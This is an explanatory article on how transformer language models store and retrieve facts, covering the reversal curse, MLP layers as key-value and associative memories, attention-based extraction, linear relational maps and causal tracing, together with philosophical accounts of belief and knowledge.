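# Factual recall in language models, the reversal curse, and whether models know facts

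## Background: stored facts, transformers and what it is to know something

In 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could name the actor Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) published this example in *The Reversal Curse*, along with a larger test on celebrities and their parents, in which GPT-4 identified the parent far more often than the child. The paper's title has become the usual name for this pattern, in which a model trained on a fact in one order ("A is B") fails to answer a question that runs in the opposite order, from B to A.

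A person who has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can normally also say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, because for that person both questions concern a single fact. Did GPT-4 know that fact, or had its training only linked one string of words to another, so that "Tom Cruise's mother" prompted "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" the way one line of a song prompts the next? The answer depends partly on how language models store and retrieve facts, which researchers have studied by examining the models' internal workings, and partly on what it takes to know something, which philosophers have debated for much longer.

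Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions about real celebrities, such as Tom Cruise, tentative because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data. The problem has persisted since 2023. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which used a different set of questions, found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. The gap disappeared when models only had to pick the right answer from a list, which suggests that something about the fact is available in the reverse direction even when recall fails.

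### Facts as triples

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use the example (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). They prompt a model with the subject and relation, "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and check whether it supplies the object.

A forward query asks for a fact in the order in which it appeared in the training data, and a reverse query asks for it in the opposite order. A fair reverse query must also invert the relation, because swapping only the names in (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) would make Tom Cruise the mother of Mary Lee Pfeiffer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a fact of the form A–R–B has the reversal B–R⁻¹–A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. The inverse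 of "mother" is "son" or "daughter". Some facts also make poor test items in reverse. "What is located in Seattle?" has thousands of right answers, so a model that answers Pike Place Market instead of the Space Needle is still correct.

### How a transformer turns a prompt into an answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design in detail, so much of what researchers know about how these models work internally comes from studying smaller, older ones such as GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or weights.

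A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Basic training repeats this step over an enormous amount of text, and companies then train the model further to turn it into an assistant. If a model completes the Space Needle prompt with "Seattle", it does so because weights that produce "Seattle" there made the training text easier to predict, not because someone entered the fact by hand.

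The model begins by turning each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage the vector reflects the token and its place in the sequence, and nothing about the neighbouring words. It is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another through it. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, slightly simplified, one layer does this:

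h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the residual stream at position i after layer l, a is what the layer's attention adds, and m is what its MLP adds.

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how relevant the earlier positions are and copies information from them in proportion. At the word "Needle", attention can bring in "Space", which helps the vector represent the landmark rather than a sewing needle. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It combines the information attention has brought together and adds associated information from its own weights. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of a layer that combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" and then adds "in San Francisco". MLP layers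 hold roughly two thirds of a typical model's weights, and researchers looking for stored facts have focused on them.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. If recall succeeds, "Seattle" gets the highest probability.

Information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones. This is because a transformer learns to predict the next token at every position of a text at once, and a position with access to later tokens could copy the answer. In the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the positions that hold her name can use information from his, but not the reverse. The sentence also trains the model to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" from "Tom Cruise", but not "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

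The reversal curse affects recall of in-weights information, which a model learned in training, but not the use of in-context information, which is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when its prompt contains "A is B". For example, if the prompt states that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, GPT-4 can infer that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise.

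### Belief and knowledge

Philosophers use "belief" for the ordinary attitude we have when we take something to be the case. In this sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), believing something doesn't require reflection or imply doubt. For example, people believe that they have heads, though they rarely think about it.

Knowledge takes more. What a person knows must be true, and most philosophers hold that true belief is still not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) has the case of William, who flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason at all, that it will land tails. It does. William's belief was true, but he had made a lucky guess. The traditional remedy is to require justification as well, meaning adequate support for the belief, and almost every epistemologist now thinks that even justified true belief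 can fall short of knowledge. (The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had a counterexample around the year 770: thirsty travellers head for what is in fact a mirage, and find water under a rock at that very spot.)

"Know" may also have a looser sense. Someone who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only want a count of the students who answer "Vienna".

Researchers commonly say a language model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) object that the same model may answer Berlin there but Hamburg in "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __". They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, on whether language models currently know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while the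 computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. More said such models could know things in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists.

Some of this disagreement may come from different views of belief, since on the traditional account knowing something requires believing it. Two of these views matter most here.

Interpretationism is the view that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that are best explained and predicted by ascribing them. Its best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on provisions. We can explain all of this by supposing she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, having that belief consists in fitting this sort of pattern. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program would therefore have beliefs too.

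Representational realism is the view that to have a belief is to have an internal state with the right content and causal role. The Encyclopedia calls it representationalism and reports that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of it. On this view, when Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, Kai stores a representation of the fact. Days later, during a video about molluscs, that representation causes Kai to mention the fact.

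The two views lead to different conclusions about Rudolfo, an alien from the same encyclopedia entry who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. His behaviour is normal by human standards in every respect. Suppose he turns out to have no internal representations of the right sort. An interpretationist can still say that Rudolfo believes tax returns are due on April 15, but a representational realist has to deny it.

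To a representational realist, it matters a great deal whether some state inside a language model represents the fact about Tom Cruise's mother and produces the answer. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, suggests that activations, the temporary values a network computes while it processes a prompt, might correspond to beliefs that are active at the moment. Associations in the weights might, on this view, correspond to standing beliefs, which people keep while they are asleep or thinking of something else.

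An interpretationist looks first at behaviour. A failed reverse query makes it harder to say that GPT-4 believed Mary Lee Pfeiffer to be Tom Cruise's mother, whatever mechanism caused the failure. Knowing the mechanism can still help predict how the model will answer new questions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) adopts a distinction between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is sufficient for belief, and supplemented interpretationism, which adds background conditions. One reason to add them is that some pure versions seem to imply that thermometers have beliefs. If a condition concerns a system's inner organisation, an interpretationist must also study its mechanism.

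### String association and one-way links

To test the suspicion that GPT-4 had only associated strings, we need to define a string association. It is a link between word sequences in which one sequence makes another more probable, and it fails when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same.

Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which is about as pure a case as possible. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another in the training text. It can learn that "Obama" is likely after "Barack", but that link has nothing to do with a person and doesn't help it complete "The 44th president of the United States was".

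On what Beckmann and Queloz call the deflationary view, large models do the same sort of thing on a much greater scale, matching statistical patterns in words without any grasp of what the words are about. They reject this view, partly because of an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers there found a direction in the vector space of Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the input names the Golden Gate Bridge, describes it, mentions it in another language or shows a picture of it. A link between strings of text would not carry over to pictures. When the researchers forced the activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The experiment does not show that every stored fact involves representations of this kind, and Beckmann and Queloz expect cruder mechanisms to exist alongside them.

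A model could also store a fact as a one-way link between representations of things, which would be more than an association between strings but less than full knowledge. In Beckmann's simplest illustration, a single weight connects a representation of Michael Jordan to a representation of being a basketball player. Activity in the first produces activity in the second, however the text refers to Jordan. The weight doesn't work in reverse, so the model would need another link to get from basketball to Jordan, and training may not have created one. Real models spread both representations over many neurons, but the same principle applies. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found signs that even models trained to answer in both directions store the two directions as separate entries.

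A model with a one-way link from Tom Cruise to Mary Lee Pfeiffer would name his mother under any reasonable wording of the question, but would not name her son however the question was worded. A model with only a string association would also fail to name the mother if the wording differed enough from the training text. GPT-4's failure on the reverse question is consistent with either case, because that question changes both the wording and the direction. A better test keeps the direction fixed and varies the wording, by paraphrasing or translating the question or by replacing the name with a description. Even then, a right answer is weaker evidence of a link if the training data also contained the new wording, which outsiders can seldom check for commercial models.

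## How a transformer retrieves a stored fact

Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", a model that recalls the fact continues with "Apple". The subject comes first, the relation follows, and the model must produce the answer at the last word, "by". To find out how models combine the subject and the relation, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, disabled parts of two models in turn and measured the effect. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, so the results describe only successful recall.

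"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" concludes that recall has three stages. Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the model's early layers build a vector at "Music", the last token of the subject, that carries many attributes of Beats Music. Information about the relation then moves to "by". In the later layers, attention at "by" extracts the owner from the vector at "Music".

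### Attributes gather at the last token of the name

Attention first combines the parts of the name "Beats Music" at its last token, "Music", as it does with "Space" and "Needle". The MLP layers can then add attributes of Beats Music at that token.

To see what the vector at the last subject token contained, Geva and colleagues converted it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, which the model itself does only after its last layer. For the subject Iron Man, the top-scoring tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured the share of each subject's top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. The share was close to 50% in the upper layers. For the vectors the model starts from, averaged over the tokens of the subject's name, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

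This measure is loose, because a word can appear in an article about Iron Man without being a fact about him, and reading a middle layer as words is only approximate. It is more useful for comparing components. When the researchers set the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. Meng and colleagues had already pointed to MLP layers at the same token, using a different method, causal tracing.

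Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "Music" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the owner, the founder or the year of launch. The model therefore has to retrieve many attributes at once and select among them later.

### The relation arrives, and attention extracts the answer

Geva and colleagues traced the next stage with a method they call attention knockout. They blocked the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. It fell by up to 60% when they blocked the subject, and by 35% to 45% when they blocked the other words, which express the relation. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, even when the prompt put the relation first. Some information may have reached the final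 position indirectly through other tokens, so the method identifies routes that matter without ruling out others.

Newer models show a similar separation between subject and relation. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) studied four models from the Llama and Qwen families with 1 to 8 billion weights. They recorded what attention added at the position just before the answer and trained a simple classifier to identify from it which of five relations the text expressed. The classifier was right about 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to about 65% when it received only what attention had drawn from the last token of the subject, so most of the usable information about the relation came from elsewhere in the text.

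At this point "by" holds the relation and "Music" holds the attributes. Geva and colleagues examined the vector that each attention layer added at the final position, and counted an extraction whenever the vector's top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2% of prompts, while MLP layers did so for 31.3%. The right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was not merely copying the most prominent item there. Extraction also depended on the earlier enrichment, and fell by up to half when the attention layers were given an early version of the subject's vector, from before the MLP layers had added much to it.

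Attention layers move facts stored in MLP layers, but they also store some facts themselves. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head's weights determine where it draws information from and what it copies. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some head linked a token of the subject's name directly to the answer. The roles of attention and MLP layers also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-type models, but reports that in models based on Qwen, factual associations are concentrated more in attention than in the MLP layers.

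### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

An MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote it like this, leaving out constant terms:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

The vector x is the input to the layer. Each neuron in the layer has a key, which is a row of K, and a value, which is the matching row of V. The layer first multiplies x by each key to measure how well they match. The function f then sets negative matches to zero, which leaves one coefficient per neuron. The layer multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds up the results. If x matches only the seventh key, with a coefficient of 2, the output is twice the seventh value.

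Keys and values are only a way of writing the layer, so the researchers tested whether they correspond to anything recognisable. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys. For each key, they found the 25 passages of training text that produced the highest coefficients, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Passages for keys in the lower layers often shared only their last word, such as "substitutes", while those for keys in the upper layers more often shared a subject, such as television shows.

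The values were harder to interpret. If a value stores what comes next, its top-scoring token should match the word following the passage that most strongly activated its key. In the first ten layers the two almost never matched, and in the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but most neurons showed no match. A layer's output also usually depends on many neurons together. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron.

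These results support describing an MLP layer as a key-value memory more than they support the idea that each fact has its own neuron. Most patterns in the published examples concern types of text, such as passages that end with a time range, rather than facts about a particular person or place.

### Two facts in one matrix

Meng and colleagues instead treat the second matrix of the MLP layer as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. In this model, the key is the pattern of activity across all the neurons in the layer, and multiplying it by the matrix gives the value. So a fact corresponds to a combination of neurons and doesn't need a neuron of its own.

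A small example shows how one matrix can hold two facts. Take the four unit vectors of a four-dimensional space:

- a = (1, 0, 0, 0) stands for Daphne Barrington, an invented film director
- b = (0, 1, 0, 0) stands for her film
- c = (0, 0, 1, 0) stands for Uriah Hawthorne, an invented composer
- d = (0, 0, 0, 1) stands for his composition

To store both facts, multiply each value, written as a column, by its key, written as a row (the raised T marks a row), and add the results:

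W = baᵀ + dcᵀ

The product baᵀ is a grid of sixteen numbers with a 1 in row 2, column 1, and zeros everywhere else. The product dcᵀ has its 1 in row 4, column 3. Together they make:

```
    | 0  0  0  0 |
W = | 1  0  0  0 |
    | 0  0  0  0 |
    | 0  0  1  0 |
```

Multiplying W by Daphne Barrington's vector retrieves her film, and multiplying it by Uriah Hawthorne's retrieves his composition:

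Wa = b(aᵀa) + d(cᵀa) = b × 1 + d × 0 = b

Wc = b(aᵀc) + d(cᵀc) = b × 0 + d × 1 = d

The terms in brackets measure how well the input matches each stored key. A unit vector's match with itself is 1, and its match with a perpendicular vector is 0. The columns of W for b and d contain only zeros because neither was stored as a key.

In this version, the first neuron is active only for Daphne Barrington, so the neuron-by-neuron view would describe it just as well. But the calculation only requires the keys to be perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose we use a different set of four perpendicular unit vectors, in which a is (½, ½, ½, ½) and c is (½, ½, −½, −½). Wa is still b and Wc is still d, but now every neuron takes part in both facts. Someone who examined the neurons one at a time would not find one that is active only for Daphne Barrington, although the matrix still retrieves her film perfectly.

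Beckmann points out that any such multiplication has two readings. The columns of W show what each input retrieves, and the rows show which inputs each output responds to, as if the layer were detecting a pattern. The two readings are mathematically equivalent, so we can't tell from the algebra alone that a layer is recalling something. Beckmann suggests calling it recall when a single input feature contributes most of the weight behind an output. W meets this condition, but no one has yet tried the criterion on a trained model.

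A real model has to store far more keys than there are perpendicular directions available, so some keys will overlap. Suppose Uriah Hawthorne's vector is instead c′ = 0.6a + 0.8c, which still has length 1 but leans towards Daphne Barrington's. Storing the facts in the same way now gives

W′a = b + 0.6d

Her film still scores higher, 1 to 0.6, but the output also contains some of his composition. A slightly wrong input can erase that lead. For example, both answers score 1 when the input is a + 0.5c. Meng and colleagues use a formula that sets the weights to minimize the total error across all keys. It removes the interference completely for two overlapping keys, but generally can't once there are more keys than dimensions.

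In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this interference, which they call cross-talk, in full MLP layers. A Hebbian memory is a matrix built like W, by adding one product of value and key for each fact. They prove that any MLP layer can be rewritten as such a memory, with one term per stored example, after a non-linear transformation of the inputs and a correction for overlap among the keys. The proof requires the stored examples to be varied enough for that correction to exist. The theorem shows that the linear associative memory is more than a convenient simplification, but because it covers every MLP layer, whatever its training, it can't show which facts a particular model has stored.

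They also show that the number of facts an MLP layer can store grows almost in proportion to its number of weights, which is close to the best any storage method could achieve. Models that assign facts to individual neurons fall short of this. In another experiment, they inserted a fact-storing MLP into a small transformer whose attention had to pick out the key from irrelevant tokens. At a size where the MLP could retrieve every fact from a clean key, the whole system still made mistakes. Attention delivers a noisy key, so the right answer has to score well above the others.

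### An attempt to decode the lookup

Trained models may store facts in combinations of neurons. In 2023, interpretability researchers tried to work out how a model looks up facts for one simple task. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model, the names of 1,500 athletes and studied how its early MLP layers looked up whether each played baseball, basketball or American football.

In a simplified model of how a transformer recalls which sport an athlete plays, the first two attention layers combine the tokens of a two-token name, and five MLP layers then turn the combination into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. With almost everything else removed, the model was still right 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes.

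The team couldn't explain how the five MLP layers retrieve the sport. One hypothesis was that the first few layers convert each name into its own arbitrary code, and the rest look up the sport from that code. If so, the sport should be unreadable until the lookup begins. Instead, it became gradually easier to read from one layer to the next, which ruled out a clean division between the two steps. The team couldn't trace the lookup to specific neurons, or even to a single layer, and largely gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work.

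They suggested that there may be little to find. Nothing about the name Tim Duncan implies basketball, so the model has to memorise the pair, and nothing in training favours an orderly way of doing so. This fits the associative view better than the neuron-by-neuron view, but a failed search is weak evidence because other methods may succeed. The neuron-by-neuron view still has defenders. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with sparse autoencoders, a popular method that trains a separate network to extract interpretable features.

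### Several contributions to one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that Pythia 2.8B retrieves facts less selectively than the three-stage account suggests. In that account, attention uses the relation to pick the one right attribute. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so they could estimate how much each one raised or lowered the score of each possible answer. For attention heads, they could also separate the contribution of the subject's tokens from that of the relation's.

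Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads draw almost entirely on "Colosseum" and raise the scores of its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads draw almost entirely on "country" and raise the scores of many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain", regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers at the final position raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest score because it is the only answer that all of these components raise.

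Attention heads that draw on the subject can contribute irrelevant attributes. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still considerably raises the score of "basketball". This does little harm as long as the other contributions favour countries.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a test for whether a number is divisible by 6. A number gets one point if it is divisible by 2 and one point if it is divisible by 3, and it passes if its total exceeds 1.5. The number 12 scores 2 and passes, while 8 scores 1 and fails. Neither rule is enough alone, and the test contains no list of multiples of 6.

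They used a small set of prompts written by hand, and counted a fact as recalled if the right answer was among the model's top ten. They also found signs that in larger models, the heads that respond to the relation depend more on the subject. Still, the result makes it harder to say what a model has stored about the Colosseum, because part of the support for "Italy" comes from components that would support it just as much if the prompt were about the Eiffel Tower.

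### Relations that a linear map can read off

For some relations, the whole process after enrichment comes close to a single matrix multiplication. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a map of the form

LRE(s) = W_r s + b_r

where s is the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and the output approximates the vector from which the model reads its answer. The matrix W_r and the constant vector b_r are the same for every subject of a relation r, such as "plays the instrument". The researchers estimated them from eight examples per relation, by calculating how small changes in s would change the model's output and averaging the results. Then they tried the map on other subjects.

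They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For 48% of them, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. For others it failed badly. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched more than 6% of its answers. The map tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, possibly because there are too many such names for the model to encode this way at a single layer.

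A map could match the model's answers without reflecting how the model produces them, so the researchers also ran it backwards. The vector for Miles Davis leads to "trumpet" and the vector for Cat Stevens leads to "guitar". Inverting the map gives the change to Davis's vector that ought to turn "trumpet" into "guitar":

Δs = W_r⁻¹(o′ − o)

where o is the output vector for "trumpet" and o′ the one for "guitar". The researchers added such changes to the subject's vector and let the model continue. For almost all relations, the edits succeeded more often than the map had matched the model's answers, which is good evidence that the model uses the information the map picks out.

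The maps can also reveal facts that a model fails to state. If a prompt contains the claim that the capital of England is Oslo twice and then begins the sentence a third time, GPT-J nearly always repeats "Oslo". Across 11,891 such prompts, its top answer was correct only 2% of the time. A linear map applied to the subject's vector ranked the correct answer first 54% of the time. The vector therefore often contained the right information even when the model gave a false answer, which matters to anyone who identifies belief with an internal state.

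Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that linear maps also work for some relations and not others in a newer open model, OLMo-3-7B. A linear map matched the model's answers 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals but only 7.5% for people's fathers. To explain the difference, they built a readout that estimates what the model is likely to output about a subject after the neutral words "is known for", with no information about the relation. The higher this readout ranked the model's answers for a relation, the better the linear map for that relation tended to work, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. They infer that a linear map's success depends largely on how prominently the subject's vector already carries the answer.

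Parents, the relation in the Tom Cruise example, are among the hardest cases. When OLMo-3-7B wrote freely about people, it mentioned the mother's name for only 10% of them, although that figure includes people whose mothers it may never have learned about. The linear maps did even worse for parents than the readout predicted, perhaps because there are hundreds of possible answers. Scores for some other relations are inflated because these studies check only the first token of an answer. For 54 of 91 people, the first token of the name of the university they attended was "University".

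### Facts stored in the subject's own vector

The matrix W stores facts in the weights of an MLP layer and uses the vectors for people as arbitrary labels. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) describes an alternative in which the subject's vector itself contains the facts. Daphne Barrington's vector would be a sum of vectors for her film, her birthplace and her native language, and the MLP would only select the part needed to answer the question.

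A one-layer transformer can provably work this way with short vectors. For N subjects and R relations, the required length grows with R × log N, so going from a thousand subjects to a million only doubles it. Every subject needs its own vector, so the facts still take up space, but in these vectors rather than in the MLP.

Training produced this arrangement without anyone building it in. The researchers trained small models on random facts and found that the subjects' vectors were approximately sums of attribute vectors. They then froze a trained MLP and gave the subjects new vectors built from a different set of facts. The model answered questions about the new facts, which would have been impossible if the MLP had stored the old facts as keys and values.

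These were one-layer models in which each subject was a single token. In a real model, "Michael" and "Jordan" each appear in many people's names, so their starting vectors can't contain everything about the basketball player. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that for such names the structure may emerge in the middle layers instead. Rohweder and colleagues use the same idea to reconcile the two accounts. They propose that the early and middle layers look up attributes, much as W does, and add them to the vector at the subject's last token, and that the relation then selects from this enriched vector.

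## Where in the network a fact is found

A fact's location inside a model can mean three things. It can mean the weights that store the fact, such as those that link the Eiffel Tower to Paris. It can mean the vectors that carry the information while the model processes a prompt. Or it can mean the parts of the model without which it would no longer answer "Paris".

The parts of a network that store a fact can differ from the parts that carry it or are necessary for recalling it. Suppose an attention head copies "Paris" from the word "Tower" to the end of the prompt. The head is necessary for the answer and its output carries the information, but its weights may store nothing about Paris, because it would copy "Rome" from "Colosseum" just as well. Weights that do store the fact may be unnecessary if other weights store it too. Testing which parts carry information or are necessary is easier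 than testing which parts store it, and researchers have often drawn conclusions about storage from the easier tests.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL, measures how well a model's internal states can restore the right answer after noise has hidden the subject. It runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

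1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every vector it computes.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The model loses much of its information about the Space Needle and will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the corrupted run with restoration, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they put back the vector from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there without further interference.

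Two formulas compare the runs:

TE = P(o) − P\*(o)

IE = P\*, clean h(o) − P\*(o)

Here o is the right answer, P(o) is its probability in the clean run, and P\*(o) is its probability in the corrupted run. P\*, clean h(o) is its probability in the corrupted run when the researchers restore the state h. The total effect, TE, is how much the noise lowers the probability of the right answer. The indirect effect, IE, is how much restoring h raises it again. If "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 40% in the corrupted run with one vector restored, the total effect is 50 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30.

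Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27% in the clean run, and the noise lowered it by 18.6 points on average. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt brought the answer back, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer from those vectors. They also found an unexpected second group of influential vectors, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the drop.

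This shows that the vector at the subject's last token carries information that the model can use to answer. To find out which components put it there, the researchers restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. At that token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. These figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers at once, because restoring a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect. Even the original evidence therefore suggests that several layers build up the information together.

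In another test, they restored a vector at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then no longer brought back the answer, while those from higher layers still did. Freezing attention had no comparable effect. A vector from a low layer apparently identifies the subject but doesn't yet contain the answer in a usable form, which the MLP layers above it provide. The test can't distinguish whether those layers supply "Seattle" from their own weights or convert something already present into a form that later layers can read.

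Meng and colleagues settled on the first explanation. Their hypothesis locates a factual association in three respects:

- in the MLP layers,
- in the middle of the network,
- at the point where those layers process the last token of the subject.

Attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also conjectures that any of the middle layers could store any given fact, and tests this by rewriting facts in a single layer with a method called ROME.

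Some of their own examples don't fit the pattern. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows". It is "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, and "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. The model may not have stored anything about Madame de Montesson's death, since a French title is enough to suggest a French city. A trace can sometimes show that a correct answer was a guess.

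### How much the trace depends on the method

Instead of adding noise, researchers can hide the subject by swapping it for a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring the MLP layers at the subject's last token five at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring the layers peaked clearly around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found, but with swaps the peak was barely noticeable. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps.

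Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never arise with ordinary text and breaks some of its mechanisms. Their evidence is tentative and comes from a different task, in which the model has to work out who received a gift. They don't dismiss the results obtained with noise, and for some arithmetic problems the swap gave the sharper peak.

The two methods also differ in what the restored layers must recover. Noise removes almost all information about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a landmark. Swapping in the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, so the restored layers only have to supply what distinguishes Paris from Rome. Part of the peak seen with noise may therefore come from recovering what kind of thing the subject is.

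The wording of the prompt matters too. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, present a tool for exploring stored facts, and used it to trace several versions of the same fact in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

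Three prompts about the Space Needle were traced to layers 18, 14 and 14. These results cover only two facts and six prompts in total, although Benz and colleagues mention that others behaved similarly. They say that the variation needs a proper study, and that the traced layers tended to fall in the same region of the network. The results are compatible with storage somewhere in the middle layers, but they show that naming a single layer based on one prompt is risky.

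Two of the Eiffel Tower prompts are identical up to the word "Tower". Information flows only from earlier words to later ones, so in the clean run the model computes the same vectors for that part of both prompts. It therefore can't have looked up the fact at layer 16 for one prompt and layer 20 for the other. The difference must come from how the later words use those vectors, or from the random noise. A trace depends on how the model reads a fact as well as where it stores it, so the traced layer can change even if the storage location doesn't.

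Different tests can also give different results about which component matters. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* bases its finding about attention in Qwen models partly on causal tracing. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, restoring early attention layers at the subject's last token had a large effect. But when the researchers restored the vector there and kept the single most influential attention layer corrupted, the effect shrank by only 8%, compared with 84% when they kept an MLP layer corrupted instead. In a third test, adapted from Geva and colleagues, they set the output of five consecutive layers to zero. Doing this to early attention layers substantially reduced the share of top-scoring tokens related to the subject.

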